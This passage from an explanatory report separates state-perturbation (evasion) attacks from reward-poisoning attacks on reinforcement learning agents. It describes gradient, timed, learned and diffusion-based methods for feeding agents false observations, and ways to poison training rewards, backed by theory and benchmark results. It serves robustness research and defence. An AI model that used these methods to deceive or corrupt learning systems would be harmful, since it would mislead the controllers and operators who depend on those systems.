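# State-perturbation attacks and reward poisoning in reinforcement learning: two threat models and why they are confused

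## What can an attacker change, and when?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. Robot controllers, game-playing programs and recommender systems can all learn this way.

A reinforcement learning agent depends on the signals it receives, and an attacker who can falsify them can do harm. Two such attacks are easy to confuse. A state-perturbation attack falsifies what the agent observes after training has ended. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, does not change, but the agent applies it to false information. Reward poisoning falsifies the rewards the agent receives during training, so that it learns a different policy. Each attack has its own threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants,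 knows and can change, at what stage and within what limit.

In both threat models, an attacker sits between the agent and its environment and edits numbers in transit, which is part of why people confuse them. They differ in which signal the attacker alters and whether the agent is still learning when that happens.

### The learning loop

An agent interacts with its environment in time steps. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ, which covers all the facts that matter for what happens next. In a maze, these are the positions of the robot and the walls. The agent receives an observation oₜ of that state, such as a camera image, and picks an action aₜ, such as a left turn. The environment then returns a reward rₜ, a single number (1 for reaching the exit, 0 otherwise), and moves to the next state sₜ₊₁.

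An agent's observation can differ from the state of its environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent in a maze may see only what is in front of it, and that sensor noise can corrupt even that view. Much of the theory nevertheless assumes that the observation fully reveals the state, and uses s for both. This shorthand is convenient until an attacker tampers with the observation. The observation then no longer matches the state, and the reader has to work out which of them a paper means by "state".

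The symbol for the policy is π, so π(s) = left means that in state s the agent turns left. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The discounted value of that reward is 0.86 for an agent that needs 15 steps to reach the goal and 0.84 for one that needs 17. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

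The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Murphy illustrates it with a column of five cells, where the game ends at either end of the column and entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1. If γ is 0.9 and the agent plays as well as possible after its first move, moving down from the middle cell has a Q-value of 0.9, because the reward arrives on the second move. Moving up has a Q-value of about 0.73, because the agent then has to come back and the reward arrives on the fourth move. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state, which here is moving down. So anything that reverses the ranking of two Q-values can change which action the agent learns to take.

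While the agent is learning, a second process, the learning algorithm, runs alongside the loop and updates the policy's parameters, θ. Murphy describes this algorithm as a function that takes the old parameters, the latest action, the agent's internal state and the latest reward, and returns new parameters. Reward enters through this function, since the policy itself turns observations into actions and ordinarily has no input for reward.

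### Four points of interception

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides a time step into four parts, one for each time information passes between the environment and the agent, which the paper calls the victim. An attacker can intervene at any of these four points, and the signal altered at each is an attack surface.

The first point comes just after the environment enters state sₜ. A state attack replaces sₜ with another state, s†, where the dagger marks whatever the attacker has substituted. For example, someone picks up the robot and puts it down in another corridor. The observation, the reward for the robot's next action, and the state that comes next then all depend on the new position.

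The second point of attack is the observation. The environment stays in sₜ, but the agent receives o† instead of oₜ and chooses the action π(o†). For example, a robot's camera might show a different corridor from the one the robot is in. The reward and next state still depend on the true state and the action the agent takes, so the attack has no effect at that step unless it changes the action.

After the agent chooses action aₜ, an attacker can replace it with a† before it reaches the environment. For example, the robot's controller sends "left" and the wheels turn right. The reward and next state then depend on the substituted action, even though the agent observed correctly and chose well.

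At the fourth point, the agent receives r† instead of the reward the environment produced. A false reward can change behaviour only if something is learning from it, and in McMahan and colleagues' account the victim follows a fixed policy. The next state depends on the current state and action, not on the reward, so the false reward has no further effect.

"State perturbation" almost always means an attack on what the agent perceives, though it sounds like an attack on the true state. When the agent can observe the whole state, McMahan and colleagues use the clearer term "perceived-state attack". In *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Luu, Kang and colleagues, the attacker leaves the underlying state, the returned rewards and the executed actions unchanged. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*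 (2021) makes the same stipulation in its formal model. Luu, Kang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds imperceptible noise to a robot arm's camera feed while the object in front of the arm stays where it was, whereas a true-state attacker would have to move the object.

An observation attack usually reduces the rewards an agent collects because it makes the agent act badly. The attacker hasn't altered the reward signal, so the environment still returns the correct reward for each action.

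McMahan and colleagues also ran three of the attacks on the same small task. The victim has at most 20 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step on which it enters or stays in the goal cell and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. Without an attack, it scores 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unguarded regions, at the top right and the bottom left. The best possible perceived-state attack lowered the score to −100 by using false observations to lead the victim into lava. An action attack, which forced the victim into lava, lowered the score to −160. The true-state attack did the least damage, although it looks like the most powerful of the three. It left the victim with a score of 0 because the attacker could drop it into lava, but the victim walked straight out again. The ranking comes from one grid with one layout and should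 not be taken as general, but it does show that the surfaces are not interchangeable, even when the attacker has the same aim and can interfere in the same regions.

Attackers in this literature generally try to keep their changes small. Some have no fixed limit and look for the smallest changes that work. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019), for example, lets the attacker alter the recorded rewards by any amount, but the attacker tries to minimize the total change. Others work within a budget, a limit on the size, number or total of the changes. Luu and colleagues let the attacker shift each component of the observation by at most a fixed amount, ε. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker add a number δₜ, of size at most Δ, to each reward. These last two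 attacks look nearly the same because both add a small bounded number to a signal at every step, but they differ in what the signal feeds into, which depends on the stage.

### Whether the agent is still learning

Training time is the period when the policy is still updating. Test time begins when updating stops, and it includes ordinary use. Luu and colleagues describe the standard test-time setting, in which a trained agent acts with fixed policy parameters θ.

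In this report, an agent counts as being at training time whenever it is learning, even if it has already been deployed. A recommender system that has been on the market for years is still at training time if it adjusts itself to every click. Zhang and colleagues call such systems "ever-learning" and point out that an attacker can target the policy itself. They cite the chatbot Tay, which continued to learn after its public release and which a group of Twitter users soon taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks.

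The distinction between the stages is older than its application to reinforcement learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it through research on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter while leaving it readable. Spammers were misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones, which changed the filter's input but not the filter itself. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues set out a broader scheme that also covered attacks on the training process.

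Researchers now call test-time attacks evasion and training-time attacks poisoning. Older papers use the terms "exploratory" and "causative". The US standards institute, NIST, uses the newer terms in its current taxonomy (2025). In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the samples given to a deployed model so that they still resemble the originals but the model makes a different prediction. Data poisoning is the kind of poisoning in which the attacker inserts or modifies training samples.

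A state-perturbation attack is therefore a form of evasion, and reward poisoning is a form of data poisoning. The borrowed words fit this pair well enough, but they name only the stage. In supervised learning that is often sufficient, because a deployed classifier usually receives inputs and no labels, which leaves little else to falsify. A reinforcement learning agent receives an observation and a reward at every step of its training, and may go on receiving both afterwards. An attacker with access to one of those channels can use it at either stage, so the surface and the stage need stating separately:

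| Signal altered | Policy frozen (test time) | Policy still updating (training time) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | **State perturbation** | Observations falsified during training |
| True state | True-state attack | Environment poisoning |
| Action | Action attack | Action poisoning |
| Reward | No effect on an ordinary policy's actions | **Reward poisoning** |

The two attacks differ in both the signal the attacker changes and the stage when the attacker changes it. Most other combinations of signal and stage have also been studied. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites several studies of perturbed observations during training, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists action poisoning and manipulation of transition dynamics (the rules that determine how one state leads to the next) alongside reward poisoning.

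### If the attacker leaves

A simple test separates the two corner cases. Suppose the attacker packs up and goes. Does the agent behave well again at once?

Once a state-perturbation attack stops, the agent's choices return to normal. Ma and colleagues describe an agent playing Pong with a policy it has already learned. An attacker alters some pixels, and the agent mistakes the position on the screen for a different one and moves the paddle down when it should move it up. They note that the policy "stays the same through the attack". When the next frame is clean, the same policy moves the paddle the right way. By then the agent may have lost a point, or be standing in lava in McMahan and colleagues' grid, but the test is only whether it now chooses as it would have chosen from that position without the attack.

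The effects of successful reward poisoning persist after the attacker leaves. Zhang and colleagues imagine a chatbot that learns from the mood of its users' replies. When it compliments a hostile user, the user feigns anger, which the system records as a negative reward. After enough of these replies, the chatbot learns not to compliment people. It still follows this altered policy with the next person after the hostile user logs off, although every signal it now receives is genuine. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, similarly distinguish test-time attacks, which change a system's decisions, from poisoning, which changes the policy that makes them.

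The words "at once" are necessary because a poisoned agent that keeps learning from uncorrupted rewards may recover. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, found that agents under intermittent attack during training could adapt by adjusting their policies. Such recovery requires more learning from clean experience, so if training stops before recovery is complete, the damage stays in the frozen policy. *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats recovering a policy after malicious manipulation as a separate problem from robustness, which is the ability to keep working during an attack. If an attacker falsified only the observations of an agent whose policy was frozen throughout, the policy did not change and does not need to recover.

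## How do false observations defeat an agent that has stopped learning?

A frozen policy always responds to a given observation in the same way, or with the same probabilities if it has a random element. The attacker can therefore search for a false observation, close to the real one, at which the policy chooses badly. One may exist, but the attacker has to find it before the agent acts. Researchers have been developing methods for this search since 2017. In the early methods the attacker considers a single moment, while in later ones the attacker plans over the whole task.

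Most of the agents in this work are neural networks. Each takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel on a screen. It combines them using a large set of stored numbers called weights, and outputs a probability or a Q-value for each action. The weights are the policy's parameters θ.

### Following the gradient

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) borrowed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from research on image classifiers. The method is easiest to follow in a network whose output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … An attacker who can change each input by at most ε increases the sum most by raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε. Each change is tiny, but their effects on the sum add up because they all increase it.

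The agents that Huang and colleagues attacked take in the last four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. If every weight had the same size and every change pushed the weighted sum in the same direction, changing each number by 0.001 would move the sum by about 28 times the size of a weight. Random changes of 0.001 would mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by only about 0.17 times that size.

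A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes around one particular input it behaves much like one, and the gradient plays the part of the weights. The attacker adds this perturbation η to the observation x:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

y is the policy's output, J is the loss, a measure of error, and the gradient ∇ₓJ lists how quickly the loss rises as each pixel value in x rises. The formula keeps only the sign of each entry, so each pixel value goes up or down by ε.

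For an image classifier, the loss compares the network's output with the correct label. An agent's observations aren't labelled with correct actions, so Huang and colleagues assume that the policy is good and treat its most probable action, a*, as correct. The loss is then −log π(a*|x), where π(a*|x) is the probability the policy gives that action, and raising the loss makes the action less likely. The attacker takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the observation x and leaves the weights θ alone, whereas training uses a gradient with respect to θ to change the policy.

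Attacking a deep Q-network (DQN) takes an extra step. A DQN estimates the Q-value of each action and always picks the action with the highest. A minute change to the pixels usually doesn't change which action it picks, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to alter the pixels. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives each action a share proportional to e raised to its Q-value. They do this only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still picks the action with the highest Q-value.

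They tested the method on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game they trained agents with DQN and with two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, TRPO and A3C. They then attacked the best-performing policies, up to three for each combination of game and algorithm. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.001 per pixel often cut an agent's return by half or more. All three kinds of agent were vulnerable, and the DQN agents tended to be the most vulnerable.

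A change of 0.001 is smaller than the step between the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary 8-bit image. Huang and colleagues point out that the original and altered images are identical once stored in that format. The attack is invisible to a person, but rounding to 8 bits would erase it, so the attacker has to add the perturbation after the software converts the image to decimals.

They also tried limiting the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels a lot. In one Pong example, the best attack under this limit drew a fake ball below the real one. For the same ε, these attacks caused the largest drops in return, though a person could see them.

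The formula requires the weights of the victim's network, which makes this a white-box attack. Huang and colleagues found that a black-box attacker, who lacks the weights, can train a separate agent on the same game, compute perturbations for that agent and use them on the victim. These transferred perturbations did less harm, especially when the two agents had learned by different algorithms. In most games, they still lowered the return significantly.

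### Choosing the moment

FGSM makes the agent's preferred action less likely without accounting for which action replaces it or how much reward the agent will lose. Every error counts the same in a classifier, but an agent playing Pong loses nothing by moving the wrong way while the ball is at the far end of the screen.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an attack around this difference. An attacker who may strike at any subset of the L steps in an episode, meaning one run of the task, has 2ᴸ subsets to choose from, far too many to compare. So they use a shortcut, the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions:

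c(sₜ) = maxₐ π(sₜ, a) − minₐ π(sₜ, a)

A large gap means the agent has a strong preference, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the choice matters. The attacker perturbs the observation only when c(sₜ) reaches a threshold β. In their Pong example, a perturbation at step 84, with the ball about to pass the paddle, changed the agent's action from "up" to "down", and the agent missed the ball. A perturbation at step 25, with the ball far away, did not affect the reward. Each perturbation pushes the agent towards its least preferred action, which is more likely to reduce the reward than an arbitrary wrong one.

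Across five Atari games, this strategically timed attack did as much damage as attacking every frame, while perturbing about 25% of frames on average. Lin and colleagues tried different thresholds to find the lowest rate that did equal damage. An attacker who couldn't experiment would have to guess the right threshold for each game.

Their second method, the enchanting attack, steers the agent to a state of the attacker's choosing. It works in a cycle:

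1. The attacker trains a video-prediction model to forecast what the screen will show after a given series of actions.
2. From the current state, the attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes come closest to the target, samples again around those, and repeats until it has a plan.
3. The attacker perturbs the observation so that the agent takes the first action in the plan.
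4. The environment moves on, and the attacker plans afresh from the new state.

Lin and colleagues chose targets without bias by playing random action sequences from a saved point in the game and using the states they ended in. With targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model was less accurate.

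### The worst possible false observation

Both of these methods use rules of thumb. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, worked out what the worst possible attack would be. They start from the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a discount factor γ and transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds an attacker and a limit on what the attacker may do:

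- For every state s there is a perturbation set B(s), which contains the false observations that the attacker may substitute. For images or sensor readings, B(s) usually contains everything within ε of the true values.
- The adversary is a function ν that picks one member of that set, so ν(s) is in B(s).
- The agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), its policy applied to the false observation.
- The environment moves from the true state s, with probabilities p(s′|s, a).

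Let Ṽ(s) be the return that a frozen policy π can expect from state s under the worst possible adversary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that it satisfies this equation:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

For each permitted false observation ŝ, the attacker works out how likely the agent is to take each action and uses those probabilities to calculate the expected reward plus future value. The attacker then picks the observation with the lowest total. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation to any initial guess for Ṽ converges to the correct values, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

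The false observation ŝ appears in the equation only as the policy's input. In state s, the attacker can therefore cause only actions that the policy would take at some observation in B(s). An attacker who can replace the agent's action outright is not restricted this way, so they can always do at least as much harm. This agrees with McMahan and colleagues' grid, where the action attack drove the score lower than the perceived-state attack did.

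Confusing the true and false states can weaken an attack. Several methods use a critic, a network that estimates Q-values, to search for an observation that leads the agent to a low-valued action. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, an influential 2018 version evaluated Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the value of the action as if the agent were in the false state ŝ. The agent will act in the true state s, so the attack should use Q(s, π(ŝ)), and they found that this correction made it more successful. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a critic-based attack, which traces the critic's gradient back through the policy network to the observation to find the change that leads to the most damaging action.

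### Training an agent to attack

The equation for Ṽ closely resembles the one that describes an agent's own best policy, except that it has a minimum over observations where the agent's equation has a maximum over actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that the resemblance is exact. Finding the worst attack on a frozen policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the attacker as the learner. The attacker's state is the true state of the environment. Its "action" is the choice of a false observation ŝ, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The chance that it reaches state s′ is

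p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

The attacker can treat the victim as part of the process that turns a false observation into a next state, because the victim's policy is fixed. If the victim were still learning, the same false observation could lead to different actions over time, and the attacker's problem would keep changing.

Standard theory then guarantees, under mild conditions, that a worst attack exists. The attacker can carry it out without randomness or memory by choosing one fixed false observation for each true state.

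The same group tested this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, first attacking an agent in a small grid with a target and several traps. The agent stored its policy in a table, so it had no neural network to exploit, and it reached the target easily when not under attack. By reporting a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, the attacker made the agent run into a trap repeatedly and never reach the target. Part of the vulnerability therefore lies in the policy itself, which can be optimal when observations are accurate and still fail when the reported position is off by one cell.

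For larger tasks, the attacker was a second neural network. At each step, this network reads the true state and proposes a perturbation, which is clipped to fit within ε. The victim acts on the perturbed state, and the attacker's network learns from the negative of the victim's reward. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's weights or gradients, but it must be able to run the victim many times.

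The victims were simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. The table gives their average returns over 50 episodes. "Robust Sarsa", the strongest attack from the 2020 paper, learns the frozen policy's Q-values from runs of the policy and then follows their gradient.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
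| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

All the attacks on a given robot had the same limit on the size of each perturbation. Random noise within that limit reduced the Ant robot's return by only about 7%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered far more than its size. Robust Sarsa made the Ant and HalfCheetah robots stop moving, while the learned adversary made them run backwards, which gave them negative returns. The learned adversary only approximates the worst attack, because a neural network trained by trial and error may not find it, so the true minimum return could be lower than these figures.

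Freezing a victim and training an attacker against it has become a standard way to measure robustness. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), for instance, uses a DQN as the attacker in its experiments.

### Why the defender may have no best policy

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that does at least as well as every other from every starting state and chooses actions using only the current state. A policy that applies one unchanging rule to the current state is called stationary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that when an attacker can falsify observations, a best stationary policy may not exist.

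Their example has three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, arranged in a ring, and two actions, "stay" and "move on". The agent earns 1 for moving on from S₁ or staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 on every step has a return of 100. The attacker knows the agent's policy and may report any of the three states at any time. The table gives the return from each starting state under the worst attack.

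| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attacker, the first policy is perfect and earns 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the attacker reports S₂ when the agent is in S₁ and S₁ when it is in any other state, so the agent always takes the wrong action. The coin-tossing policy ignores its observations, so false ones have no effect on it.

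A best policy would have to earn as much as "always stay" from S₂ and S₃, and more than its 0 from S₁. Whatever the attacker reports, the agent must never leave S₂ if it is to earn 100 from there, and must sometimes leave S₁ to earn anything from there. It cannot do both, because the attacker can make S₁ and S₂ look the same. Any policy that does better from one starting state therefore does worse from another.

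This attacker is unusually powerful because B(s) contains every state, and the proof shows only that a best policy can fail to exist, not that this usually happens. The proof also applies only to stationary policies. An agent that remembers earlier observations has more information about the true state, and in the grid with traps, a policy with a small memory removed almost all of the attack's effect.

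### From faint noise to false scenes

An attacker limited to small changes in each pixel usually cannot change what an image shows. The noise may confuse a network, but the pedestrian at the crossing is still in the image, and a defence that removes the noise can recover the scene. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that recent defences owe much of their success to this weakness in the attacks. Their own attack, SHIFT, replaces the scene with a different, believable one.

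SHIFT uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a realistic picture is left. Sun and colleagues train the model on recordings of normal play to produce the next frame from the preceding frames and actions. During the attack, a gradient adjusts each step to steer the picture towards frames that make the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second adjustment at each step, from a detector trained to recognize abnormal frames, steers the picture back towards what the game normally looks like. The diffusion model does not have to be retrained for each new victim, but the steering uses the victim's policy and Q-values, and the attacker also sees the true state at every step.

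SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O builds each false frame from the true history. In Sun and colleagues' driving example, it erases the pedestrians at a crossing and leaves the rest of the street unchanged. SHIFT-I builds each frame from the false frames the agent has already seen, so the agent sees an imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing.

One set of tests used Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, in which an undefended DQN agent scores 34.1 without an attack. The attacked agent used DP-DQN, a defence that removes perturbations with its own diffusion model. PGD in the table applies the gradient attack repeatedly, and changes at its limit of 15/255 per pixel are large enough for a person to notice.

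| Attack on every frame | Score | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 15/255 per pixel | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| Rotating the image by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Rotation changed more of the agent's actions than SHIFT-O did but lowered its score less. As in Lin and colleagues' Pong example, the drop in score depends on which actions change as well as how many.

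The attacks do less damage when they are less frequent. When SHIFT-O attacked at a quarter of the steps, chosen by a rule much like Lin and colleagues', an agent with another diffusion-based defence, DMBP, still scored 31.0 in Freeway. In the shooting game Doom it scored 65.4, against 75.4 for an undefended agent that was not attacked. SHIFT-I did far more damage at the same nominal rate, cutting the DMBP agent's Freeway score to 14.6. But that rate counts only the frames designed to provoke a bad action. SHIFT-I also shows the agent generated frames between attacks, to keep the false trajectory consistent, so the agent is misled throughout.

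Sun and colleagues also describe a trade-off between three aims. An attacker wants false frames that change the meaning of the scene, follow naturally from what the agent has just seen, and stay close to the truth. No known attack fully achieves all three. SHIFT-O's pedestrians vanish from one frame to the next, which a careful detector could catch. SHIFT-I's frames follow smoothly from each other but drift so far from reality that a single true frame would expose them. Small pixel noise is consistent and close to the truth, but it doesn't change the meaning of the scene.

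SHIFT is a "perturbation" only in a loose sense, since the false frame can differ greatly from the real one, but it still attacks only observations. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' model, the set B(s) now contains believable scenes instead of slightly altered pixels.

### Attacks that use their own history

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the perturbations small and tried to coordinate them over time. Their attack, AAT, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to generate each perturbation from the recent sequence of states, actions and earlier perturbations. It reads this history through three windows of different lengths to capture both the last few moments and longer trends.

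AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks, and many of those were poor. He and colleagues therefore score each recorded perturbation by its advantage, A, which is how much better it served the attacker than would be expected in that situation. Estimates of this kind can be wildly too high for situations that are rare in the recordings, so they replace A with

Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|)

For small values this nearly equals A, and it can never exceed 1/λ, where λ is a chosen constant. During an attack, one network predicts the highest advantage achievable in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match that prediction.

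In the game Breakout, He and colleagues compared AAT with eight other attacks. The table gives the victim's average score over ten runs for some of them. The black-box attackers worked out their perturbations on a substitute agent.

| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 426.6 | 355.8 | 426.6 |
| FGSM | 34.3 | 40.6 | 118.3 | 130.3 |
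| Strategically timed | 57.7 | 44.4 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 20.2 |

PPO is another widely used training algorithm. The 2017 method still removes about 90% of an undefended agent's score when the attacker has the agent's weights. AAT's advantage is clearest when the attacker doesn't have them. AAT also needs only one pass through a network, so it takes 2.2 milliseconds per perturbation in Breakout, compared with 8.4 for FGSM.

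The attacks differ more in strength against defended agents. He et al. attacked Pong agents protected by three defences. FGSM lowered the score of an adversarially trained DQN agent only from 17.9 to 16.1, while AAT lowered it to −10.2. AAT did the most damage in eight of the twelve combinations of defence and training algorithm, and earlier learned attacks did the most in the other four.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that the worst attack on a frozen stationary policy needs no memory, so an attacker that knows the current state well enough gains nothing in principle from knowing its own past perturbations. This is a reason to doubt He and colleagues' view that AAT owes much of its success to the links between successive perturbations. History may still help a network learn a good attack from limited data, or help against a victim that has memory. SHIFT-I uses history to avoid detection,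 which the theory does not cover.

AAT's strength also depends heavily on the quality of the recordings it learns from. In the game Qbert, a DQN agent scored about 17,900 without an attack. AAT cut this to 237 when trained on "expert" recordings, but only to 5,021 when trained on recordings of random attacks. In Seaquest, AAT trained on random attacks barely lowered the agent's score, from 2,385 to 2,326. The expert recordings came from FGSM attacks that had destroyed more than 80% of the victim's return, so much of what the 2026 attack learned came from the 2017 one.

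## How do false rewards change what an agent learns?

An attacker who falsifies rewards during training causes the agent to learn wrong ratings for its actions. The agent picks the action it rates highest, so the attacker can influence its choices without misleading it about its surroundings.

### How one false reward spreads

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a table with a Q-value for every pair of state and action. After each step it updates the entry for the action the agent has just taken. Zhang and colleagues, who imagined the chatbot with the hostile user, write the update under attack as

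Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α) Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [rₜ + δₜ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a)]

The square brackets contain a new estimate of the action's value, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The attacker adds δₜ to the reward. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate. If α is 0.9, a δₜ of −1 immediately lowers the entry by 0.9. The next unpoisoned reward for the same action removes nine-tenths of that error. But an agent seldom repeats an action it rates badly, so the error may take a long time to correct.

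The error also spreads to other entries, because the update for each move includes the best Q-value in the state it leads to. If that value is wrong by some amount, the value of the move becomes wrong by γ times that amount, the value of the move before it by γ² times that amount, and so on.

This spreading can defeat a carelessly planned attack. In Murphy's column of five cells, with γ at 0.9, moving down from the middle cell is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth 0.729. Suppose an attacker wants the agent to move up. A penalty of 0.18 on each move down from the middle cell is larger than the 0.171 gap but doesn't close it, because an agent that moves up must later return and move down from the same cell. The penalty therefore lowers the value of both actions, and moving down remains better until the penalty exceeds 0.9, the full value of that move. A bonus of 0.18 for each move up from the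 middle cell works, because the agent can shuttle between that cell and the one above it, collecting the bonus on every second move.

Designers also alter rewards for legitimate reasons, as in reward shaping, which adds rewards to help an agent learn faster. Its best-known form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ma and colleagues distinguish shaping from poisoning by goal, since shaping aims to reach the same policy sooner.

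### How large must the false rewards be?

Zhang and colleagues worked out when an attacker can and can't succeed against Q-learning. Their attacker knows the environment and the algorithm, reads the agent's current Q-table, and may add any δₜ between −Δ and Δ to each reward. The attacker wants the agent to follow a target policy, which may prescribe actions in only a few "target states". The attack succeeds if the agent departs from that policy on only a limited number of steps, however long training lasts.

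An attacker who adds the full Δ to every reward raises the agent's estimated return by

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ)

With a γ of 0.9, this is ten times Δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that no sequence of false rewards can do better in the long run: every Q-value eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of its correct value. At most, then, the attacker can push the best action's value down by that amount and a rival's value up by the same amount, which closes a gap of 2Δ/(1 − γ). If the gap between the best and second-best actions is wider than this in every state, their order can't change. The limit below which the agent is safe is therefore

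Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap between best and second-best action in any state

In Murphy's column the smallest gap is 0.171, so an attacker who can alter each reward by less than about 0.0086 must eventually fail. The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably. It does not limit the harm done before the agent settles on the correct policy.

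An attacker with a particular target policy faces a stricter test, because the attack has to reverse the ranking in every target state, including the most difficult one. Let G be the largest gap, over all target states, between the best action and the best of the actions that the target policy allows there. Two more thresholds follow:

Δ₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × G

Δ₃ = (1 + γ)/2 × G

Below Δ₂, the attacker can't hold the agent to the target policy, though the agent may not settle on the correct policy either. Above Δ₃, the attacker can always succeed, which Zhang and colleagues prove by constructing the attack. They start from the Q-table the attacker wants the agent to learn, which raises the correct value of each target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers that of each competing action by the same amount. They then calculate the rewards that would produce this table. A reward equals an action's Q-value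 minus γ times the value of the next state, so changing each Q-value by at most Δ/(1 + γ) changes each reward by at most (1 + γ) times that, which is Δ.

The theory does not cover the interval between Δ₂ and Δ₃, which is wide. Δ₃ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times Δ₂, or 19 times when γ is 0.9 and 199 times when γ is 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with a chain of five states. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The target policy is to move right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where the agent should walk into the wall. For this task, Δ₂ is 0.0069 and Δ₃ is 0.132. Attacks in their experiments succeeded with a Δ of 0.1, so an attacker needs less than Δ₃ here.

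### Rewards in stored data

The factors (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2 had already appeared in Ma and colleagues' analysis of offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records instead of by acting. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent averages the recorded rewards for each action in each state, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and computes the best policy under these estimates. The attacker has the whole data set, knows how the agent learns, and rewrites the rewards before learning begins.

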